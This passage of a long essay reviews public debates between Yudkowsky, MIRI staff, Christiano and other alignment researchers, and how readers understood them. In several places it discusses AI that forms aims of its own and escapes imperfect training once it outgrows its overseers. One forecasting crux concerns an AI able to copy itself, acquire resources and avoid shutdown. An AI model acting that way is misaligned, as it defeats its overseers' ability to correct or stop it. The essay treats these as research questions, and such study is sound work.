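This was also one of the DeepMind team's biggest disagreements with Yudkowsky. The team agreed that the period of acute risk has to end but rejected the assumption that a few people would end it with one unilateral action. One respondent argued that most of the world would probably support not building an extremely ambitious AGI and would be content with a large number of more limited systems. On this view, AI could help people explain the danger and write better regulations.

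Yudkowsky answered that five more groups would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, and that a system that only improved public debate would not stop them. He thought that even if every large developer held back, smaller ones would eventually gain the same ability unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely, everywhere. In 2022 he mentioned such a halt only as an exception, but by 2025 he and Soares were publicly arguing for one. This made international cooperation, on which the DeepMind team had been divided, central to MIRI's plan.

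### The 2023 dispute over what MIRI had said

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that GPT-4 should have made MIRI more optimistic. In his reading, MIRI's older work treated specifying human values as a large part of the alignment problem. By specifying values, he meant giving people a function they could consult that judges outcomes about as well as a person does. GPT-4 already gave sensible answers to ordinary moral questions. Barnett said that he wasn't accusing MIRI of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values, and that he wasn't claiming GPT-4 cared about them.

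Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger replied that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and that the hard part was getting it to want the same things. Barnett thought they were answering an accusation he had said he was not making.

Part of the dispute concerned a story that Yudkowsky published in 2007, in which a machine grants wishes literally. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far away from it, so the machine blows up the building and throws her body clear. Barnett took the story to be about how hard it is to state everything we care about, and thought GPT-4 eased that difficulty because it would recognise this as a terrible outcome. Yudkowsky said he had been describing how much information a wish really contains, and had made no prediction about whether an AI could learn it.

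Barnett seems right that MIRI's older texts focus heavily on how hard it is to state human values, and that GPT-4 made it much easier to get a usable statement of them. But an AI that can judge outcomes on request may not act on its judgements, and those judgements may fail when a powerful AI searches for whatever scores best. Yudkowsky explains why they may fail in his twentieth item. Human raters make systematic errors, so a model that predicts their ratings perfectly will give high scores to outcomes that exploit those errors.

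Numbering the claims in 2022 had not prevented this kind of argument. According to item 19, nobody knows how to use current training methods to aim an AI at particular things in the world, rather than at its own sensory data and rewards. *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* originally included a section on this item. When a commenter told the author that he had misunderstood it, he disagreed but removed the section because he couldn't explain clearly why the argument seemed so weak. Another commenter read the item as claiming only that people can't aim an AI *deliberately*. A third thought it described an additional theoretical obstacle and called it false.

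### Evolution, animal breeding and the book

Several of Yudkowsky's items rely on his old example of human evolution. He added that people's desires diverged from the spread of their genes only long after farming began, with inventions such as contraception. He also said that evolution is the only known case of an optimization process producing a general intelligence. He had already heard the reply that gradient descent gives engineers finer control, and he thought people who gave this reply were ignoring the one relevant example.

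Christiano had apparently offered animal breeding as a closer comparison in 2018, but breeders are more intelligent than their animals. In disagreement 18 of his 2022 reply, he removed that advantage by imagining *humans* bred to be friendly and to accept correction. He thought they would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the breeding programme at every stage, he thought it might fail only "at a level very far beyond current human abilities". He called this conclusion much more tentative than the one Yudkowsky drew from evolution. Yudkowsky praised the post as a solid contribution.

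In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers arguing for a worldwide halt. The fourth chapter again uses evolution to explain why an AI wouldn't want what its makers trained it to want. A critic on LessWrong quoted Christiano's breeding argument and asked what MIRI's answer was, having found none in the chapter's supplementary material. The critic agreed that superintelligence was terrifying and had given copies of the book to two mathematicians, but wanted an argument that would persuade sceptical experts.

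#### MIRI staff reply

Duncan Sabien, a member of MIRI's staff but not a technical researcher, answered with an analogy. A tiger's bright orange coat works as camouflage because its prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection acted only on what the prey could see, and produced a color that is conspicuous to humans. Sabien expected developers to shape an AI in the same way, selecting for the qualities they know how to test while other qualities were left to chance. He said that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had reviewed his answer, as far as he remembered, and guessed that they would be lukewarm about it.

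He added that dog breeders, who start from a familiar animal and change it in small steps, still ended up with pugs that struggle to breathe. Modern AI starts out far less constrained, so he expected stranger side effects.

One commenter pointed out that selection had fully succeeded by its own measure, since prey do fail to see the tiger. By analogy, developers would get the qualities they care about, along with oddities elsewhere. The commenter asked which oddities would be fatal, noting that chatbots had made people use "delve" more often, which is unexpected but not very harmful.

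Sabien's example shows how a breeding programme could go wrong without anyone noticing, but it doesn't fully answer Christiano. The prey have fixed eyesight, whereas Christiano imagined overseers who become more capable along with what they oversee. MIRI could reply that more intelligent overseers may still not know which colors they can't see. To decide between them, we would need to know whether better overseers find their own blind spots faster than a more capable AI creates new ones.

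#### How predictable training is

The critic was more concerned by another of Sabien's arguments, that many different AIs could pass the same tests and most of them wouldn't be what the developers intended. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules, so they are more likely to learn some of the rules that fit the training data than others.

Suppose an AI must answer yes or no in 16 situations, and training fixes the answers in ten. There are then $2^6=64$ rules that fit. If each were equally likely, the intended one would have a chance of 1 in 64. Now suppose that each extra bit needed to describe a rule halves its chance, and that the intended rule is ten bits shorter than each of the other 63. Its chance becomes

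$$\frac{2^{10}}{2^{10}+63}\approx94\%.$$

Joe Rogero, another MIRI employee, asked why the simplest rule should be a safe one. The same calculation gives 94% to a disastrous rule if that rule is the shortest. The critic agreed that MIRI had to answer this question, and added that Yudkowsky's twentieth item at least addressed it, unlike the argument from counting possible AIs.

The critic also disputed the book's claim that an AI's preferences might be so chaotic that training it twice would give different results. Draxler and colleagues (2018) showed that networks from separate training runs can be connected by a continuous series of networks that all perform well. Moschella and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on different data can represent information so similarly that one can use another's representations without extra training. These results suggest that training is more regular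 than the book implies, though neither group measured what a powerful AI would want.

The critic thought today's language models were fairly safe because they mostly imitate text written by people, which developers can read. The critic expected this to change once AIs trained other AIs on machine-made data faster than anyone could check it, when a badly chosen reward could be fatal. Rogero replied that most AI companies already seemed to plan to build superintelligence this way. The critic answered that it still matters which explanation of the danger is right, because the rules in a treaty to halt AI would depend on which training methods are dangerous.

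## What readers learned from watching

Several people who followed these exchanges later wrote about what they had learned, some of them in the LessWrong Review, where members look back each year at older posts and vote for the best. Reviewers of Yudkowsky's 2018 objections said the post had helped them understand Christiano, even though Yudkowsky was arguing against him. One reviewer, who still thought about the post often, found it useful to read Christiano's ideas in the words of a researcher who was sincerely explaining why they didn't convince him, with Christiano's replies alongside. Another said it was perhaps the first real conversation about Christiano's work they had seen between two people who deeply disagreed.

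A third reviewer remembered Christiano's remark that few problems lie midway between solvable and impossible. In the post, Christiano says this about only one kind of mathematical problem, but he did hold the more general view, which is on Taylor's list of intuitions.

Zhu's FAQ drew the strongest praise, from the researcher who said it helped bring them to Christiano's agenda. Other readers stayed confused. One still couldn't tell HCH from the amplification step of IDA. Another thought that even the first round of distillation would need technology good enough to upload a human mind. A third pointed out that Zhu wrote about "Paul" throughout and gave his surname only in the acknowledgements. People who gave up on the FAQ had little reason to review it, so the reviews probably make it look clearer than most readers found it.

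### Whether to argue in public

One reader couldn't tell whether the argument under the FAQ was productive. Most of the progress seemed to come from Christiano rejecting Yudkowsky's interpretations one at a time, which is slow because there are many more wrong interpretations than right ones. The reader asked why the two men didn't spend a weekend together and settle the matter, since either might change his mind about something important.

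Another reader replied that a private meeting might be more efficient but would leave everyone else with only the result. This reader valued seeing how Christiano and Yudkowsky thought, and believed that the field most needed more people like them. The first reader wanted the two men to learn from each other, while the second wanted onlookers to learn from both, and an exchange can do one of these well and the other badly.

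MIRI's 2021 series was much larger. A reader who admired its openness noted that the conversations came to 198,846 words, or over thirteen hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The reader asked whether anyone planned to summarize them. Bensinger, who had prepared most of the logs for publication, didn't plan to. He preferred that readers write partial, in-depth summaries that explained what had changed their own minds. Volunteers made an audio version, and others offered about $230 to anyone who would give each speaker a different voice.

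Issa Rice, who keeps notes on the field in the public wiki Issawiki, called the third session between Ngo and Yudkowsky "frustrating to read" in *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*. Rice thought it had too much about the principles of good reasoning and too little about AI. Ngo seldom stated his own opinions, so Rice found it hard to see why Ngo was asking his questions. Rice thought Soares framed the issues well and wished Soares had made the others stick to them.

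Ngo's separate statement of his own view was received no better. Rice had expected a clear case for optimism but found a series of loosely connected points, and reread the text several times to work out the argument. In Rice's reconstruction, AGI is hard to build because it needs long training in rich environments, which allows more time. Meanwhile, narrower AI produces convincing examples of misalignment. These persuade the United States and China to stop anyone else from developing advanced AI, which requires about as much competence as banning chemical weapons. Rice was still not sure that Ngo meant this.

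A reviewer who helped edit the first Ngo conversation thought it might be the best of the series. The reviewer had supported people whose plans assumed that MIRI's arguments were false, and called this one of the biggest mistakes of their life. The reviewer thought engaging more closely with the conversations would have prevented it, but had set many of those plans in motion before the conversations came out. The reviewer also found the argument "closed off", because someone who accepts it has little idea what to do next, and wanted to read a conversation between two people who accepted it.

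### Readers' notes compared with the originals

Readers can find a text clear and still misunderstand it, so notes that we can check against the original are better evidence of what they learned. The fullest notes under the 2018 post are by a reader called Eli, who said he wrote them mostly for his own understanding.

Eli restated the middle of Yudkowsky's argument as a dilemma. If the AI imitates people very exactly, it needs enormous computing power and must already be superintelligent, so the scheme can't start until such an AI exists. If it imitates them inexactly, it either isn't very intelligent or may pursue hidden aims while appearing human. Eli added that Christiano accepts inexact imitation and relies on other checks, which require a smarter agent that people can already trust.

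Eli's summary is good. Yudkowsky's argument runs over several pages, changes direction three times with phrases such as "on the other other hand", and is never set out as a dilemma. Eli also noticed that Christiano's checks depend on a trusted overseer, which Yudkowsky hardly discussed. But he left out Yudkowsky's view that an imitation exactly like Christiano, except slightly less intelligent, would be fairly safe. A longer note by Eli is closer to what Yudkowsky wrote. In it, he allowed that an inexact imitation might work, depending on how it differed from the original, and added that people would want a guarantee that it differed only in safe ways.

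Eli also tried to explain in his own words why imitating an expert is harder than beating one. He argued that there are many ways to be as skilled as someone, but very few ways to be indistinguishable from them. Yudkowsky's reason was that the imitator needs all of the expert's abilities on top of its own, and he concluded that a perfect imitator would be smarter than any human. Eli understood the claim that imitation is harder and found a sensible argument for it, but his argument doesn't support Yudkowsky's conclusion about intelligence. For example, only one string of digits matches a random telephone number, but remembering it takes no great intelligence.

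Eli then tested the objection about bureaucracies against real companies. A company can do things that no employee could do alone, and it usually misbehaves only moderately, which he attributed to executives who understand the overall plan. He concluded that some groups of limited agents would run a dangerous process without understanding it, but a hierarchy with a good view from the top might not. This reasonably answers the claim that *no* such group can be trusted. However, Yudkowsky was objecting to an arrangement in which nobody knows the overall picture, so it would lack the informed executives Eli credited for companies' behavior.

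In one note, Eli said he thought Christiano regarded combining small agents as an open problem, but after searching for ten minutes he couldn't find where Christiano had written this, and he wondered if he had made it up. Christiano was apparently replying to this note when he forecast that good demonstrations would appear within one or two years, which was one of the few claims in the thread that anyone could later check.

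Other commenters corrected themselves during the discussion. One had used "corrigibility" for an AI that does only what its overseer would approve of. When another asked whether the word meant accepting correction, the first acknowledged confusing two ideas and edited the comment. The commenter who asked about uploading a mind had first described splitting up the task of imitating a brilliant scientist's thinking over a year. Christiano answered that people would split up the scientific problem instead. The commenter accepted this and rewrote the question but was still unconvinced, which led to the discussion of scientists who work for a week or ten minutes each.

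Rice's notes on the 2021 conversation similarly name two cruxes, though Rice disliked the third session. One was whether AI too weak to be frightening could end the period of acute danger. The other was whether people would have a long period in which to study such AI and learn to align its successors. Issawiki states Yudkowsky's answers to both firmly but qualifies Ngo's with "seems to think". This fairly reflects a conversation in which Yudkowsky stated his views and Ngo mostly asked questions. Rice's notes also show that a reader can find an exchange badly organised and still identify what the participants disagree about.

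### Questions that brought out a crux

After the 2021 series, one reader asked why Yudkowsky saw consequentialist cognition almost everywhere while other thoughtful researchers didn't. Part of the answer was confusion over the word "consequentialism", which one commenter had taken in its ethical sense. Once corrected, the commenter thought that most researchers working on long-term alignment would agree that consequentialist cognition mattered. The remaining disagreement was over how certain to be that training produces a process with its own aims inside the AI.

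The reader then went back to a 2017 Facebook exchange to see whether Christiano had overlooked the problem. Yudkowsky had posted what he called an oversimplified account of their disagreement. In this account, Christiano treats learning from examples as a basic operation that machine learning can perform faithfully, and wants to combine such operations into an aligned system. Yudkowsky expects any black box that can predict complicated human judgements to contain a mind with aims of its own, much as natural selection produced people.

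Christiano called this a mostly correct picture and even agreed that a black box of unlimited size would kill its users. He was hopeful because developers would have an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 before they tried to build one with an IQ of 200, so the trusted system would never be far behind the new one. Shlegeris guessed that Yudkowsky would reply that even the first step needs a learner powerful enough to contain such a mind. Christiano answered that the first step needs only 2017-level AI, so anyone who believed otherwise should be able to say which tasks existing systems couldn't do safely.

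The 2021 conversations led the reader to suspect that other researchers were making a mistake. After reading a conversation from four years earlier, the reader concluded that Christiano had seen the danger. The remaining question, which both sides could argue about, was whether machine learning could help a person think for longer without searching through dangerous plans. The only counterargument the reader knew of was the assertion that help with anything important already requires such a search.

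#### Why alignment might be harder to learn

A reader of the first Ngo conversation accepted that somebody would eventually run a powerful AI carelessly, but couldn't see why there was no easy way to run one safely. If people reward competent answers that they can still understand, competence carries over to harder questions. The reader asked why alignment wouldn't carry over too.

Another commenter replied that almost any complicated long-term reward encourages competence, because it helps with nearly every goal. Alignment improves only if the reward captures what people actually want, and small errors in the reward can undo that improvement. The reader then offered two cases. Humans act less in line with what natural selection favors as they gain more power over their surroundings, and individuals who gain great power often abandon their society's values. In both cases, imperfect training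 worked while the learner was weaker than whatever trained it, and failed afterwards. The reader couldn't think of a natural counterexample and moved towards the commenter's view.

This is among the clearest signs of reasoning that readers left. The long conversation had left a point unclear, so the reader asked about it in the comments, identified the step that answered the question, and looked for cases against that step. Shah had asked Yudkowsky and Soares the same question and was not fully persuaded. The two cases are also only loosely comparable to training an AI, so a careful reader could have weighed them differently.

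#### Why a theorem prover can't solve alignment

Yudkowsky had conceded to Ngo that a superhuman theorem prover might be fairly safe. In the closing question session, a reader who thought part of alignment was a mathematical problem asked why researchers couldn't state that problem precisely and let the prover solve it.

One reply was that nobody can state it. Anyone able to write down a theorem saying that an AI would put two identical strawberries on a plate without destroying the world would already have done "250% of the work". Another reply went through an example. Think of an agent as a function that takes a description of how actions lead to outcomes and returns an action:

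$$(A\to O)\to A.$$

We could ask the prover for a function of this kind that always picks the best action. It exists, but it works by comparing every possible action, which no computer could do in practice. We could instead ask for a function that finds a good enough action within a fixed amount of computation, but someone would still have to define "good". And to build a function that provably does this, people would probably have to understand intelligence better than other developers must to build a dangerous AI.

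The question turned a general warning about powerful AI into a narrower disagreement over how much of alignment people can state formally. Someone who expects to find good formal statements soon has reason to be more hopeful than Yudkowsky.

#### Concrete futures and separate hopes

Another participant in that session noticed that Yudkowsky usually described futures he expected, while his opponents often said only that something was possible. Christiano answered that he considered many futures and gave each a probability. He thought much of the difference was in how they communicated. Shah also said he was describing a spread of probabilities.

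A reply on Yudkowsky's side illustrated the worry with numbers. Someone who thinks about each property separately can believe they are picturing a number that is both even and odd, and hopes about AI might conflict in the same way. Suppose half of all plausible futures have a slow takeoff, and half have governments that act in time. If the two were independent, a quarter of futures would have both. But if governments act only when a fast takeoff frightens them, no future will have both. The remedy was to describe at least one good future in detail and check that its parts fit together.

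Shah pointed to a scenario he had written some years earlier, but said the scenario was mostly about what organisations would do, whereas he thought the main disagreement was about how intelligence works. He also rejected the suggestion that other researchers left it to Yudkowsky to find the flaws in their plans. He said they looked for flaws themselves and often disagreed with Yudkowsky about what the flaws were.

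#### A reader with a position of his own

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, wrote a proposal for corrigible AI soon after the first Ngo conversation, partly in response to it. In the question session, he asked whether anyone thought the proposal was doomed in principle. Another reader asked what behavior he expected from a corrigible agent, because the newer conversations had left them less sure what the word meant. Their uncertainty was reasonable, since the two sides use the word so differently.

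In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that aligning AI is much harder than most researchers who focus on language models think, though not as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, and he lists the cruxes of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. He expects future AI to differ enough from today's language models that many of the reasons for optimism about those models won't apply to it. Because he can say where he disagrees with each side, he probably understands much of both positions. But Byrnes is a professional researcher and would have learned much of this without the exchanges.

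### Summaries by other people

Many people read these arguments only in summaries. In his newsletter, Shah reduced the 2018 post to four objections, each followed by Christiano's reply. He added that he was most worried about whether people could split up important tasks and about the dangers of inexact imitation. The four objections are recognisably Yudkowsky's, but Shah stated them with more confidence. Yudkowsky had written that he might be wrong about needing fourteen million samples for each bad predictor, while Shah reported without that caveat that the method needed millions for each. Yudkowsky had also said that the harm done by an imperfect imitation depends on the kind of imperfection, but in Shah's version any imperfection quickly brings the old problems back.

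In one reply, Shah wrote that Christiano was optimistic because "there is no optimization pressure to be unaligned". A reader quoted this under the original post as the fundamental reason for not trusting Christiano, and accused him of wilful blindness. Christiano answered that removing such pressure was his *goal* and that he had never claimed to have reached it. He listed three sources of pressure he was still struggling with: people deliberately optimizing to compete, ideas that spread through a group because they are good at spreading, and harmful scheming that sometimes arises in the people themselves. He said the reader could fairly argue that his writings gave no real grounds for optimism about these.

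The reader made this mistake even though Christiano's own words appeared higher up on the same page. Shah's summary was short enough to remember and quote, but it was wrong about the one word that mattered to this reader. Even a fair-minded summary can therefore mislead people who know an exchange only through it, especially if they already distrust one side.

In 2022 the writer Scott Alexander brought Yudkowsky's long conversations with Ngo and Christiano to a wider audience by retelling their arguments in two essays on his blog, *Astral Codex Ten*. He also questioned Yudkowsky in a chatroom discussion, "Alexander and Yudkowsky", which begins with comparisons to human moral development and covers how hard it is to get the right goals into an AGI and when AI systems behave as consequentialists. Both topics had already taken up much of the 2021 series. Alexander, an experienced explainer,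 still wanted to ask about them, so other readers probably did too.

Bensinger summarized the debate differently, by listing important questions on which people in the field disagreed. He grouped them under alignment, deployment, the spread of information, the path to AGI, and the actors who might build it. The questions include whether alignment is hard in the way that writing a secure operating system is hard, and whether early warnings would help. Bensinger didn't attribute answers to anyone, so the list can't misrepresent anyone's views, but readers can't learn from it who believes what or which questions are cruxes. A blogger who doubted that human-level AI would ever arrive, and who had read only parts of the 200,000-word series, found the list useful enough to copy for future reference.

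### Controlled studies of watching and arguing

None of these readers took a test before and after reading, and nobody compared them with people who had read an ordinary explanation instead. Derek Muller and colleagues made such a comparison in physics teaching in *Saying the wrong thing* (2008). They randomly assigned 364 first-year university students to a short lecture on Newton's first two laws, a longer lecture with extra material, a lecture that stated common mistakes and corrected them, or a dialogue in which a student made such mistakes and a tutor discussed them. Students who saw the mistakes improved more than those who saw the short lecture. The benefit was greatest for students who knew little beforehand, and seeing the mistakes did not harm the others' learning.

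Muller later described this research in a video on his YouTube channel, *Veritasium*. He said that students found a standard explanation clear, but their average score rose only from 6.0 to 6.3 out of 26. Students who watched the version with the mistakes found it more confusing, yet their scores nearly doubled. If alignment readers are similar, we can't infer much about what reviewers learned from whether they call a text clear, and Rice's frustration is only weak evidence against the value of the Ngo conversation.

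*Observing Tutorial Dialogues Collaboratively* (2008), by Michelene Chi and colleagues, compared five ways of learning to solve physics problems: having a tutor, watching a recorded tutorial with a partner, watching it alone, studying with a partner, and studying alone. Pairs who watched a recording learned as much as the students in it. Chi and colleagues put this down to the partners explaining things to each other. In two experiments published in 2017, pairs of students learned more from recorded tutorials than from recorded lectures.

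These results support the annotated format of 2018, in which one person states a misunderstanding and another corrects it. They also suggest that readers who joined the comments learned more than those who only read. But a physics tutor knows the right answer, and the students in these experiments could find out which person on the screen was mistaken. When Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree, there is no such tutor to identify the error. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how readers learn what each man believes than of how they learn who is right.

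In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested how argument affects people who disagree about AI. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of whom were forecasters with excellent records, spent eight weeks reading, writing and debating. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median was still about 167 times the sceptics', down from 250 times.

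The two groups did find cruxes. Of those that would be settled soon, the best was whether independent testers would find, before 2030, an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even that answer was expected to close only a small part of the gap between the groups. They were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years was about 30%, compared with about 40% for the worried group, so much of their disagreement was about how soon the danger would come.

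The participants learned something about where they disagreed, though their forecasts hardly changed. They argued for weeks, which is more than most readers of a transcript do, and there was no comparison group that only watched. Still, a reader of Christiano and Yudkowsky could also learn where the two disagree without changing their own estimate of the danger, so an unchanged estimate doesn't show that the reader learned nothing.

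## Whether readers picked sides

"Picking a side" can mean three things. A reader may understand a research agenda, find it convincing and join it. A reader may defer to others on a conclusion without being able to say why it is right. Or a reader may come to distrust one of the groups, or stop contributing for fear of how people will react. Joining an agenda isn't a fault, since good arguments ought to persuade people, and deference is sometimes sensible. Hostility and silence do the most obvious harm, because they remove objections that could have corrected someone's mistake.

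The best evidence that readers picked a side is a researcher who took up Christiano's agenda partly because of Zhu's FAQ. There is more evidence that readers stayed silent, were distrustful or deferred to others.

### Silence

In June 2022 a mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment commented on Christiano's list of agreements and disagreements. The student had privately written a similar list when Yudkowsky's 43 reasons came out. Yudkowsky asked why the student had kept it private. He worried that people expected both him and others to attack them for disagreeing with him.

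A commenter answered that Yudkowsky was causing this himself. The commenter argued that when a respected figure writes a long, angry post about how useless everyone's efforts are, a large proportion of readers conclude they should keep quiet, even if they think they have a solution. The commenter thought this might apply to everyone except established people such as Christiano.

Another researcher thought this was unfortunately true, but recommended treating Yudkowsky as just a source of claims and checking each one. Someone objected that most people can't ignore social pressure, and that anyone who disagrees with Yudkowsky on LessWrong has to meet a higher standard to be heard. The researcher accepted that the pressure was real and said the advice was only meant to help people think for themselves. One reader said they would never post their own questions and criticisms there. Another wanted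 Yudkowsky to be the first to judge their plans, because someone who makes no effort to look professional is easier to read.

The student then gave reasons for keeping the list private, in order of importance. The main one was that turning it into a proper post would have taken a lot of work. People might also have dismissed it as the ramblings of a newcomer, and someone better known would probably publish a better reply, as Christiano did. Finally, the student felt anxious about posting anything and feared that their anger at Yudkowsky's post would show.

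The commenter's "large proportion" was a guess, and we can't learn the true figure from comments because people who stay silent don't write any. The student's account is more detailed, but it comes from one person, who did speak up in the end.

### Distrust

After Christiano corrected the reader who had misread Shah's summary of the 2018 post, the reader raised a different objection. They said that amplification assumes engineers can keep the system's surroundings free of adversaries, and that Christiano had dodged this point for years. They therefore didn't trust him "to think clearly enough to not destroy the world".

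Christiano named three of his essays that discussed the problem. Another participant said the topic was more technical than the reader was allowing, and that the reader's combative tone made it impossible to find out what they had misunderstood. The reader granted that they might not have been technical enough, but said Christiano hadn't been either and had less excuse, since this was his job. When someone offered another text as a counterexample, the reader called it only tangentially related, and the exchange ended.

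This reader had their own argument and was not deferring to anyone. Whether amplification can withstand hostile conditions was a good question, and Christiano had invited critics to raise it in his prize contest. But the reader turned a doubt about the method into a judgement of Christiano's honesty, and then gave little weight to his replies.

A similar dispute in 2021 ended better. In the comments on the first discussion in MIRI's series, a researcher who mentored people new to the field complained that Yudkowsky's dismissal of nearly all alignment work as fake gave newcomers the impression that nobody was doing anything valuable. Three people the mentor had worked with could think well about alignment but believed they needed advanced mathematics, because MIRI's older research used so much of it. The mentor had to persuade them that they needed it only for a few very specific problems.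 The mentor also thought MIRI's attitude had put off many machine-learning researchers.

Bensinger replied that some of this was false. He said Yudkowsky had singled out Christiano for praise, had asked for another researcher's work to appear in MIRI's newsletter, and did not despise experiments. Yudkowsky's actual complaint, he said, was that the whole field, including MIRI, was falling far short of what was needed. Bensinger agreed that many people defer too much to community leaders, and thought the remedy was to argue more about the substance. A third participant told Bensinger that he had a poor sense of how MIRI looked from outside. Nearly all of MIRI's public research was about logic and decision theory, the participant said, so someone could honestly come to believe what the mentor had said.

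The mentor then changed their mind about what Yudkowsky meant. They had thought he was calling other researchers' work worthless and accusing those researchers of only pretending to care. They now thought he meant that the work might be interesting but didn't bring a solution much closer. They also added notes to their angriest comments, asking readers to treat the judgements in them as feelings. The heated public argument did correct a misunderstanding between the groups, though this doesn't undo the effect on the three newcomers.

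### Readers who took neither side

Many readers don't fit either camp. Dai was more pessimistic than both sides in the discussion of Taylor's post, and members of DeepMind's team agreed with some of Yudkowsky's 43 items and rejected others. Eli, who wrote the fullest notes on Yudkowsky's 2018 post, said both men's views on groups of small agents made some sense to him.

The graduate student's private list shared eleven points with Christiano's, nearly all of them criticisms of Yudkowsky. But the student disagreed with both men about when alignment failures would start causing trouble. Both seemed to expect AI to become much more capable first, while the student thought many companies might have to solve alignment problems before they could sell anything. For instance, nobody can run a power grid with an AI that keeps doing unsafe things. The student was also about to teach a university course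 on MIRI-style decision theory, which they found fun but didn't expect to help with alignment.

The researcher who recommended checking Yudkowsky's claims one by one became more hopeful after reading his 43 reasons. They had expected a gloomy post and were relieved that it contained no new kind of obstacle. A reader who deferred to Yudkowsky would have become less hopeful.

These readers followed the debate without taking a side, but their comments don't show how common this was, because people who comment at length are probably more confident than those who don't.

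### Whether researchers form two camps

Political scientists call it "ideological sorting" when opinions on separate questions start to line up into two opposing packages. Sorting makes stereotyping easier and destructive conflict more likely. If it had happened in alignment, we could predict a researcher's view of corrigibility from their view of takeoff speed. Surveys could test this, but existing ones don't settle it.

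Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. About 80% had funding, and about 75% had worked on alignment for more than a year. The employers they name include OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research but not MIRI, so the sample is poorly suited to comparing MIRI's staff with everyone else.

The survey did show that researchers misjudge one another's views. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that respondents thought alignment research was unlikely to do much to speed up the development of more capable AI, but expected their colleagues to think it more likely. They also overestimated how much their community values high intelligence. Someone who tries to defer to the field may therefore adopt an opinion that the field doesn't hold.

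An earlier survey came closer to comparing the groups. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reports on a questionnaire sent to MIRI's research team and people who had recently left OpenAI, among others. An optional question asked where they worked. In *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a reader guessed that people at MIRI would put the risk at about 50% on average. The reader's own answer to one of the questions was 4%. Even if estimates differed widely by employer, that would not demonstrate two camps, because people can agree about the size of a risk and disagree about its causes.

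Respondents may also adjust their answers towards what their listeners expect, which can make a group look more united in a survey than it is. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* had noticed that they unintentionally gave unusually low probabilities of transformative AI to people who might find high ones off-putting. They had also felt uneasy about giving honest probabilities in a 2020 survey of researchers.

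One writer, going by general impression, sorted alignment researchers into five clusters of roughly equal size and warned that any such division loses a lot. Yudkowsky and Soares are in one cluster. Researchers in a second also think catastrophe is more likely than not, but for different reasons, such as the way many AI systems and institutions interact. Christiano and Shlegeris are in a third, more optimistic cluster. Christiano coined the term "prosaic", but he isn't in the cluster of that name, which is for people who mostly run experiments on machine-learning systems. This is one person's judgement, but it suggests that "MIRI against prosaic alignment" describes the famous debaters better than the field.

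People can also seem further apart than they are. The alignment researcher Seth Herd read many of the discussions to find out why the two sides still disagreed, and wrote up the results in *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*. He traced the disagreement to questions including how much to allow for human folly, how well trained values will carry over to more powerful AI, and whether the first AGIs need only follow instructions. He saw good points on both sides but worried that the field was becoming polarized, partly because he couldn't find a discussion that identified the root of the disagreement about trained values.

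A commenter suggested that most researchers accept some or most of MIRI's claims about how a powerful AI must think, with more than 80% confidence, while people at MIRI accept *all* of them with more than 95% confidence. Suppose there are five such claims, that they are independent, and that catastrophe follows only if all five are true. Then

$$0.95^5\approx0.77,\qquad 0.80^5\approx0.33.$$

The two people agree that each claim is probably true, but one expects catastrophe and the other doesn't. A reader who compared only their conclusions would put them on opposite sides.

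People's conclusions about how hard alignment is don't determine what they want done either. Herd assumed that someone who thinks alignment is very hard must want to stop AI development. Another commenter replied that a pessimist might still think government intervention would make things worse, and that an optimist might favor intervention to slow a dangerous race.

### The argument about deferring to Yudkowsky

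In 2022 Yudkowsky published the essay "Death with Dignity", in which he treated human extinction from AI as virtually certain. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, thought many readers were giving this opinion too much weight. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argued that people estimating AI risk should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is intelligent and has thought about the subject for a long time.

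His reason was Yudkowsky's forecasting record:

- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In 2008 he expected a few programmers with some deep insights and little computing power to create an AI that could rewrite itself.
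- By the early 2010s he put the chance of catastrophe at around 50%, using arguments that Garfinkel thought had large gaps.

Garfinkel said that he had picked out the bad predictions and that Yudkowsky's record would look better in a fuller review. He also noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to defer to him and has often warned against it. Garfinkel himself put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He was most concerned about newcomers, who may not know how varied opinion in the field is, and about "deference cascades", in which people defer to others who are themselves deferring.

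He later weakened his case in reflections posted under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, accepting that he hadn't shown how to weigh Yudkowsky's mistakes against his long experience and original ideas. He would also have qualified or dropped another example, about mathematical arguments that a rational agent must have consistent goals. But he stood by his claim that deference was common, and gave "Death with Dignity" as evidence. He thought the essay had a large effect although it contained no substantial new argument, and he couldn't imagine a similar essay by anyone else having nearly as much.

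This is better evidence of deference than a reader changing their mind after a long technical exchange, because there was hardly any argument to persuade readers here. But it could also be evidence of shock. Some readers may have already half-believed Yudkowsky's older arguments and only begun to take them seriously when he wrote so bleakly. Nobody recorded what readers believed the week before, so the two explanations can't be separated.

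#### Ngo's and Shah's replies

Ngo agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight, but he rejected Garfinkel's method. He thought anyone who makes big claims about a new subject will get some wrong, and that people mostly keep clean records by not making such claims. He recommended correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still deferring to the general direction of his views. Ngo thought newcomers mainly need help choosing which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had found important ones early.

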